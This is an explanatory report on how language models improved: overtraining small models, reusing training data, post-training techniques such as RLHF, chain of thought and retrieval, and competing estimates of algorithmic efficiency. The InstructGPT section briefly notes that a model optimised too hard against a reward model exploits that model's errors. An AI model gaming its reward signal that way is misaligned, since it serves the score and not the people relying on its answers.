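A company trains a model once and then runs it for every user. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs a twenty-fifth of the arithmetic that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 does.

Under the corrected formula, a model with about 41 billion parameters reaches GPT-3's predicted loss with the least training compute, 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The 20-billion-parameter model takes 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP more to train, 2.5 × 10^23 in total, but uses about 4.2 × 10^10 fewer FLOP on every token it processes. It makes up the difference after about 1.3 trillion tokens, which a service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach in just over four months.

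Epoch AI attributes the shift towards small models to the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. It says that until March 2023, developers mostly tried to minimise the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Later, running costs became a large part of total costs, and models that write out long reasoning before answering raised them further.

Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, were an early example. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion tokens, and later small models were trained on far more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the token counts for Llama 2 and Google's Gemma models, and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives those for Llama 3 and OLMo 3, a fully open model.

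| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 8 trillion | 890 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 6 trillion | 860 |

Huang and colleagues checked the published figures for 257 models. Among standard models, the median number of training tokens per parameter is about 6,800 for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Developers therefore train smaller models further past the compute-optimal point. The median for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters is about 50 times DeepMind's rule.

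Overtraining a small model takes a lot of training compute. Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. DeepMind's formula implies that a balanced model of roughly 26 to 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with half of that compute according to the published fit, or less than a fifth according to the corrected fit. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same inefficiency in models of speech and text. All the overtrained models had a higher loss than the estimated optimum for their compute, and the gap was largest for the smallest model, which was trained on 940 times the optimal amount of data.

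The LLaMA models provide a rough check on the claim that small models got smarter because of longer training. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, trained on 1 trillion tokens with a quarter of GPT-3's compute, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. But DeepMind's formula predicts that it should have had a slightly higher loss than GPT-3 (2.017 against 2.002 under the published fit, and 2.049 against 2.009 under the corrected one). The formula's errors are too large for this to be proof, but it suggests that something besides the length of training, such as the choice of text or the network design, helped LLaMA.

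Repeated sampling gives developers another reason to overtrain. If a user can ask for many answers to a hard problem and keep a correct one, a small model can make more attempts for the same money. Roberts and colleagues tested this with models of up to 901 million parameters, holding both the training budget and the running budget fixed. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, a 37-million-parameter model with about 3,100 training tokens per parameter got 27 attempts at each item and solved 49.9 percent. The best model trained near DeepMind's ratio had 455 million parameters, got only two attempts, and solved 27.3 percent. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks.

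They count an item as solved if any attempt is right, so the advantage applies only to work where someone can recognise a correct answer, such as code that has to pass a test. Several of the tasks were also far too hard for models this small, with winning scores around 1 percent.

### Limits of heavy overtraining

Overtraining can also make a model worse after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. Copies trained on more text always did better before the tuning, but afterward the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance fell to about the level of a copy trained on half as much text.

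They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as they train. Adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's parameters did more damage the longer the model had trained. Instruction tuning also changes the parameters, and past some point the damage outweighs what the extra training had added. They found the same pattern in models of 15 to 90 million parameters that they trained from scratch. This matters because the saved copies of OLMo-1B differed in how large their parameter adjustments were when they were saved, which alone could have produced the result.

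Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama 3 8B, at 1,900, is below that level, but the typical model with under a billion parameters is well above it. Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned their models and found that the best number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat but stayed well above DeepMind's ratio.

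Size does not completely determine how good a small model can get. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, a design in which the network's final internal state for each token becomes part of the input for the next. It uses about 20 to 27 percent more compute per training token and has the same effect as adding 10 to 19 percent more parameters. That gain doesn't justify the extra compute when text is scarce. But at 400 tokens per parameter, with two passes through the text, the method saved 44 to 48 percent of the compute, because an ordinary model of that size had little left to gain from another pass. A developer who could accept a larger model would still do slightly better by enlarging it without feedback, so the method, like overtraining, mainly suits people who need a model to stay small.

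### How far the supply of text stretches

Balanced scaling needs more text as well as more money. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Public text written by people grows much more slowly than training budgets, and developers discard much of it as low-quality. Huang and colleagues even say that high-quality text, not compute, now limits next-token training.

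The obvious remedy is to use the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied how well this works. Their main finding, as Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, summarise it, was that up to about four epochs (complete passes through the text) are nearly as good as fresh text. They described the fading value of repetition with a formula for effective data:

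effective data = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R / R\*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses value. Huang and colleagues fitted an R\* of 14.6 for models trained on 100 different tokens per parameter. At that value, four passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is more useful than one pass over 15.6 times as much.

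Repeating text can delay a shortage of training data considerably, but only once. In balanced scaling, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer who can use each token four times can raise compute about 16-fold before the shortage starts to limit training. That increase is equivalent to moving down a little more than one row in the first table.

Later studies found that the 2023 formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because it assumes that extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that the loss eventually rises because the models overfit, learning the particular passages instead of patterns that carry over to new text. The damage grew faster than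 the number of passes and was worse for large models trained on little text.

They then tested the model size and number of passes that each formula gives. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives a model of 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and that model did better, at 17.7. It saw fewer than one token per parameter, a lower ratio than GPT-3's. DeepMind's rule assumes that fresh text is always available. When it isn't, the best use of extra compute can again be to train a larger model. This is the opposite of overtraining, and it makes the finished model more expensive to run.

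Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

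The two studies conflict on when training on a pool of 500 million tokens stops yielding gains. Chai and Xiong predict that loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and about five passes over the data, and that any further compute raises it. Lovelace and colleagues were still making progress on a pool of that size with a model more than ten times larger. Chai and Xiong used different training settings, and their prediction covers only models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, which excludes the kind of model that worked best for Lovelace and colleagues.

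The penalty for repeating text depends heavily on training settings. Weight decay, a standard setting, discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero during training. When Lovelace and colleagues made it ten times stronger than usual, the penalty fell by about 70 percent. So the published limits on reusing text partly reflect settings that developers chose for plentiful text, and these limits have room to improve.

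### A small fall in loss can be a large gain in usefulness

These calculations concern loss, but people use models to do tasks, and performance on those can improve by a larger percentage. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, 8 percent lower than Gopher's 7.75. But it gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers than Gopher on MMLU, and more than a third fewer on a reading-comprehension test for high-school students.

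One reason is that many tasks take several steps and one error can spoil the result, so a modest improvement in accuracy per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing correctly. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes correctly 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

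Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) recounts an analysis by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP did little better than chance on MMLU and on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Models trained with around ten times as much compute did much better. Loss had been falling smoothly, but a forecaster watching only the test scores would have seen little progress before the jump.

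Accuracy on a task usually follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the model's loss on that task, and Roberts and colleagues use this curve in their predictions. On the lower flat part, reducing the loss barely improves accuracy. On the steep part, a small reduction improves accuracy a lot, and near the top there is little left to gain. Shrinking returns in loss can therefore accompany growing returns in usefulness for a task in the middle of its curve, and no returns for a task that models have already mastered.

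Loss is still a good guide to which of two similar models is better. Huang and colleagues compared 71 pairs of models trained with equal compute, and in 59 pairs the model with the lower loss also did better on a broad set of tasks. The link is weaker after post-training. In the OLMo-1B results, the copy trained on the most text was better at predicting text but performed worse as an assistant.

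## What did the other techniques of the period add, and could they be repeated?

In early 2022, people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI had trained both models on the same amount of text, so the difference came from what it did to the small model afterwards. Researchers found many such techniques between 2021 and 2023, most of which cost very little to apply. Some improve a given model only once, while others keep improving it as developers add data or compute.

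### Instruction tuning and human preferences

A model trained only to predict text doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of further story prompts. Instruction tuning trains a model to carry out such requests.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google's researchers tested whether a model tuned to follow instructions could also follow them on new kinds of tasks. They grouped existing language datasets by type of task, tuned a model called FLAN on all the groups but one, and tested it on the remaining group. For example, a model tuned on translation and sentiment analysis had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. FLAN showed promise at doing unfamiliar tasks from a written instruction, without the worked examples that GPT-3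 relied on.

OpenAI added human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They trained it to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, written by a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of many other prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score (r) such that:

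probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred to it about 73 percent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, against 41 percent of GPT-3's. But there is little evidence that the extra training added knowledge. Scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell, and the researchers had to mix ordinary next-token training back in to recover most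 of the loss. The final model's training took about 1.6 percent as much compute as GPT-3's.

Getting a model to answer the question at all is a one-time gain, but preference training is closer to a repeatable method. The training penalizes drift because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model optimized too strongly for a high score produces answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting fresh rankings of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model, then repeating the process. Ouyang and colleagues point this out, although most of their own rankings came from models trained only to imitate.

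Adding more public datasets looked less promising. When the same team tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's collection, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting model's 78 percent of the time. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18 percent of OpenAI customers' requests. Google still extended the approach to its 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, later in 2022, calling the result Flan-PaLM. In 2026, instruction tuning and preference training are both routine in building a chat assistant, and developers often use other models to do part of the ranking.

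### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some techniques need no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems before each question, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3, but included the steps that led to each answer. The model then wrote out its own steps before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The GPT-3 models were probably versions that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

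| Model | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than before, while the largest ones roughly tripled their scores. The technique also helped only on problems that need several steps. On one-step problems, the largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent.

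Wei and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning itself caused the improvement. To see whether the extra compute from producing more tokens was enough, they had the model write a row of dots before answering. It did about as well as with no reasoning, and the same was true when it gave its reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with easy problems but not much with GSM8K. The improvement seems to have come from writing intermediate results in words, which the model could then build on.

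A user can't get the same improvement again by asking for reasoning twice. But the reasoning can get longer and better, and researchers quickly found ways to improve it. Some prompted the model to write a plan or follow-up questions before answering, and others trained models on reasoning the models had generated. Asking for reasoning in the prompt is largely obsolete as of 2026, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length without being shown how.

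### A short second phase with a different task

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried to improve PaLM with little extra compute by briefly continuing its training on a mixture of tasks. In half of the mixture, the model predicted how a passage continues but, unlike in ordinary next-word prediction, could relate each word of the opening to the words after it as well as those before. In the other half, it filled in gaps, some a few words long and others much longer. All the text came from PaLM's original training data. The extra training, which produced a model called U-PaLM, covered about 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16 percent to the training compute.

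A partly trained PaLM that had gone through this phase matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks, although the finished model had used 2.35 times as much compute. The phase also improved the finished model's scores on 21 of the 26 tasks. Most of the score gains were small. On MMLU, for example, U-PaLM scored 70.7 percent and PaLM 69.3. But ordinary training adds so little by that stage that matching even gains of this size with it can take a lot of compute.

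Part of this saving was probably possible because the largest PaLM model was trained on little data for its size. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter, a lower ratio than GPT-3's. The 8-billion-parameter version had nearly 100 tokens per parameter, and the benefit of the extra phase shrank as that model approached its plateau. For the large model, the benefit was still growing when training ended. Tay and colleagues also attribute the difference to the large model's remaining room for improvement. Developers who followed DeepMind's ratio were already getting much of that improvement by training on more tokens per parameter.

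This looks like a one-time gain, since a model that has learned to fill gaps has less to learn from practising it again. It did combine with other techniques, and Google's researchers used it with Flan-style instruction tuning. The particular mixture never became a standard step, and large language models still learn mainly by predicting the next token. Many developers now have a separate late phase of training, but it usually changes the training text rather than the task.

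### Retrieval

Retrieval lets a language model look up information that it would normally have to store in its parameters. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search program finds the passages in a database that are most similar to it, together with the text that followed them. Extra layers in the network let the model use this material to predict the next chunk.

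Retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and this benefit held steady for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. With a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, a 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO model predicted text better than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most of a varied set of test collections. After further training on factual questions, it answered 45.5 percent of a factual recall test correctly, compared with 30.4 percent for a similar model without retrieval. It gained nothing on collections of mathematics problems and technical chat logs, probably because the passages it retrieved were of little use.

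Borgeaud and colleagues found that part of RETRO's improvement, but not all of it, came from copying. The database contained passages that overlapped with the tests, and RETRO exploited the overlap more than ordinary models did. The effect was largest on a set of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity fell from 22.96 to 3.92 with the full database. With a database of Wikipedia alone, excluding the test articles, it fell only to 18.97.

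Retrieval can be scaled up gradually. RETRO's predictions improved as the database grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion, and as the model received more passages, up to about 10 for the smallest model and 40 for the largest. Beyond that, more passages made predictions worse. Developers could also add retrieval to a finished model by training only the new layers, using 3 percent as many text sequences as the original training. RETRO's special layers did not catch on, but by 2026 assistants routinely search the web or a company's files and put what they find into the prompt. This works with almost any model and keeps its information current.

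### Compute-equivalent gains and their limits

Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for techniques of this kind from published results. Where possible, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, OpenAI trained a "verifier", a model that scores 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem so that the system can submit the highest-scoring one. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain at a factor of more than 26.

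When there was no such pair, they estimated how scores rise with compute. Training a verifier to check every step of a solution, and not just the final answer, added about 8 percentage points on a mathematics test. Increasing compute 200-fold added about 20. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain is:

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The table gives some of their estimates. LATS is a program that has a model write code, test it, reflect on what failed and try again.

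| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 2 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Retrieval (RETRO) | almost none to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| InstructGPT | none to over 3,900 | 0.3% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing from 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
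| Verifier trained on each step | 8, on top of an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | unchanged |
| LATS, on programming problems | over 10 | none | 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues found typical gains of 5 to 30 on the relevant tests across the techniques they reviewed. The extra training always cost less than a tenth of the original training, and often less than a thousandth. Their cost figure for InstructGPT is too low, since OpenAI's own figure is about five times higher, but even OpenAI's figure is small. Several of the larger gains came from using much more compute for every answer, so the developer saves on training but spends more each time the model is used.

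The estimates of the gains are less reliable than those of the costs. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate for each test, and researchers tend to publish tests on which their method does well. The estimates also depend on the baseline model. The one for chain of thought comes from PaLM, whose largest version had far too little training text for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a family of models that was probably better balanced, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. These tests involved less mathematics, which is where chain of thought helps most, so the lower figures don't refute the higher ones, but they do mean that the ninefold estimate can't be assumed to hold generally.

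A technique can appear to produce a large gain even when it did nothing useful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which counts as a more than 130-fold gain. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons hold, the gain appears only because larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on this test.

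Davidson and colleagues suspect that when several techniques help with the same task, their combined gain is much lower than the product of their separate gains, though they had little data to test this. Multiplying the gains from worked examples (26), chain of thought (9) and a verifier (26) gives about 6,000, which would make GPT-3 equivalent to a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly a hundred times the estimate they use for GPT-4, and GPT-3 with these techniques was clearly less capable than such a model would be. Their one detailed example is AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, although three of the six slightly lowered the score. Together, the six techniques were equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute.

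### Do these techniques only draw out existing ability?

Because these techniques add so little training, one could argue that their gains must run out. Next-token training takes months and trillions of words, and another 1 percent seems unlikely to teach a model much that is new. More likely, it changes which of its abilities the model uses. Chain-of-thought prompting changes no parameters, and U-PaLM's extra training used no new text. InstructGPT's training data was over 96 percent English, yet the model also became better at following instructions in French and at explaining code, which suggests that it already had the underlying skills. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that ordinary prompting shows only a lower bound on what a model can do. If post-training merely closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does by default, its gains will end once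 that gap is closed.

The idea of a one-time improvement describes many individual techniques well. Davidson and colleagues thought that some might be one-time gains, such as generating many answers and submitting the most common or highest-scoring one, because there may not be much better ways to choose.

The argument is weaker when applied to the whole family of techniques. It doesn't apply to retrieval or to tools such as calculators, which supply information and results that the model lacks. It also assumes that each model's gap is the only one available, but larger models create new gaps. Chain of thought didn't help the 8-billion-parameter PaLM but tripled the score of the 540-billion-parameter version. A technique that works once per model can therefore contribute to a continuing trend as long as developers keep building better models.

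It is also unclear what counts as an "existing ability". A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode with a million attempts at each problem did better than a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand attempts, although the larger one had used about 100 times as much training compute. In one sense the small model could already solve those problems, but a solution that turns up once in many thousands of attempts is of little use to anyone who has to generate them all. Training can make such rare successes common. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer tested the solutions, and the models then trained on the correct ones. The improved models could write the next batch, so even if each round only draws out what the model could occasionally do, the next round starts from a higher level.

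A 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence says that training on human feedback mostly directs a model's existing knowledge towards answering questions. But it argues that chain of thought is "probably not just a one-off trick", because models, like people, should do better when they can spend longer working on a hard problem and revising their answers. It describes a hypothetical model that works on one question for days, writing notes to itself. Developers have since put far more compute into this family of methods than the 1 or 2 percent that InstructGPT needed, especially into reinforcement learning for reasoning.

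The techniques that could benefit from more compute had a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as a program that ran the code, a verifier or a supply of fresh human rankings. A fixed prompt has no such signal, so adding compute soon stops helping. The need for a signal also limits where these techniques work. A computer can check millions of short programs quickly, but judging a legal argument or a business plan takes an expert's time, and a reward model trained on a few such judgements is more likely to score bad answers highly.

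## How fast has training efficiency improved, and is the trend steady?

Nearly every study finds that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls several-fold a year. The main estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things. It is much less certain whether the fall has been steady, because the usual methods assume that it was.

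### Estimating a rate without retraining old models

The cleanest way to measure efficiency is to train a model to the same target repeatedly and record the resources used each time. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard, does this. Volunteers cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. But the contest covers one small model, and it measures training time, so faster code helps as much as better learning.

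Repeating old methods at the scale of GPT-3 would cost a fortune, so researchers usually work backwards from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from DeepMind's loss formula and let its penalties for limited size and limited text shrink over time as well:

L = (A / N^0.068) × e^(−0.004t) + (B / D^0.040) × e^(−0.036t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and A and B are constants that depend on the test. The other numbers are the values that best fit the data. The formula has no term for unavoidable loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

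A year of progress shrinks the data penalty by about 3.5 percent. Achieving the same reduction with more text would take e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5, times as much, so a year of progress makes training about 2.5 times as data-efficient. The same calculation for model size gives a factor of only 1.06. Because compute is proportional to model size times data, the two factors multiply to about 2.6 a year, which halves the compute requirement every 8.7 months.

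Neither time term differs significantly from zero by itself. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their data, the resamples that gave higher estimates of progress from model size gave lower estimates of progress from training data. Only the total was reasonably stable, so the formula doesn't reliably show which kind of efficiency improved.

### What the 2024 study found

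Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The formula uses each model's publication date, parameter count, amount of training text and perplexity on Penn Treebank or one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, and only 231 models had all four. To stop a few papers from dominating, they kept at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

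Ho and colleagues report a faster rate from their preferred formula, and a wider range across formulas, in the conference version than in the preprint.

| Version | Formulas used | Time for required compute to halve | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Preprint | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months |
| Conference | Preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months |
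| Conference | Range of alternatives | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months |

Both abstracts round the central estimate of efficiency's doubling time to 8 months, which is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year and the source of the commonly quoted "threefold". The conference abstract gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or yearly gains of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. At the fastest rate, a hobbyist could match GPT-3's performance in a few years, while at the slowest, the gain would be very small compared with the growth in budgets.

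Ho and colleagues got similar numbers from a simpler check, in which they looked for later models that matched a well-known older one and plotted how much compute each had used. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months. The halving time was 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, an earlier model from Nvidia. They didn't rely on this method because the result depends so much on which older model is chosen.

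Added compute still mattered more than efficiency. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Measured in doublings, compute provided slightly under two-thirds of the total. The researchers also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains, and for more than 90 percent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

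That supports the view that scale accounted for most of the progress up to GPT-3. It is much weaker evidence about later small models, because the latest model in these comparisons is Gopher, from 2021, which was larger than GPT-3. The 22,000-fold figure is also an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues say that their work offers no compelling evidence that modern techniques could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

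### Could the historical rate be badly wrong?

The formula treats all laboratories as equally skilled in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argues that this could distort the result in either direction. For example, if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data. It therefore overestimates how much data helps and underestimates progress in methods.

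Conversely, a company with better methods may release the leading model with little data, while a weaker rival uses far more to keep up. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the formula overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the formula estimated a true rate of 45 percent a year as 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and skill was 0.5, and as 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

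A comparison with DeepMind's experiments suggests that the published rate is too high. Those experiments held methods fixed while varying the amount of text, and gave a data exponent of about 0.37 after correction, compared with Ho and colleagues' 0.040. Putting 0.37 into the earlier calculation gives e^(0.036/0.37), so a year of progress would be equivalent to only 10 percent more text instead of 2.5 times as much, and the exponential growth rate would be about one-ninth as high.

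Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there are good reasons not to adopt it. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of their data. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike. They also got similar exponents when they added a term for unavoidable loss. A gain of only 10 percent a year would be hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. Even the slowest case among them, Megatron-LM, implies about 75 percent a year.

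The criticism still makes the threefold figure much less certain. Anson Ho accepts it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also notes that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, although fixing it barely changed the results.

### Measuring ability with benchmarks

The next major estimate replaced next-token loss with benchmarks, standard tests of tasks such as mathematics and programming. Each benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability.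 Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

They then assumed a simple relationship between ability and training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models from the same family, which shared a training recipe. This avoids part of the problem Whitfill raised. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

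Twelve models are few for estimating k, and the estimated yearly gain is sensitive to its value. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of 4-fold, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. With a lower k, less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three model families, the plausible range is from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

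Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. With a slope of 0.168, that growth adds 0.27 units of ability a year, while better methods and data add 0.30. Their sum is close to the 0.55 units by which the best models actually improved. Efficiency therefore appears to have contributed about half of recent progress. That is a larger share than Ho and colleagues found for most of the earlier period, although the comparison is rough because the measures of progress differ.

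### Scher's estimate of catch-up

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Scher measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and ability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he plotted every new record for the least compute used to reach it, then fitted a line through the records.

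The lines covered models from 2023 to 2025, and their slopes varied widely. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell 2.1-fold a year, while for a score of 45 it fell about 30,000-fold. The median was 16-fold. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Taking other research into account, he estimates 20-fold overall, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

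Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the result was largely due to two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. Almost any competent successor looks like a breakthrough when such a model is the starting point. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also thought the method was plainly unreliable because it produced slopes in the tens of thousands.

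Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah conceded that he had been wrong about the two models, though he thought the average fell a lot for so few data points removed. He still expected the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training text, and newer models do more computation when they answer. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. Their forecasts for one particular score over the year from September 2025 were fairly close, at about 20-fold from Scher and 13-fold from Shah.

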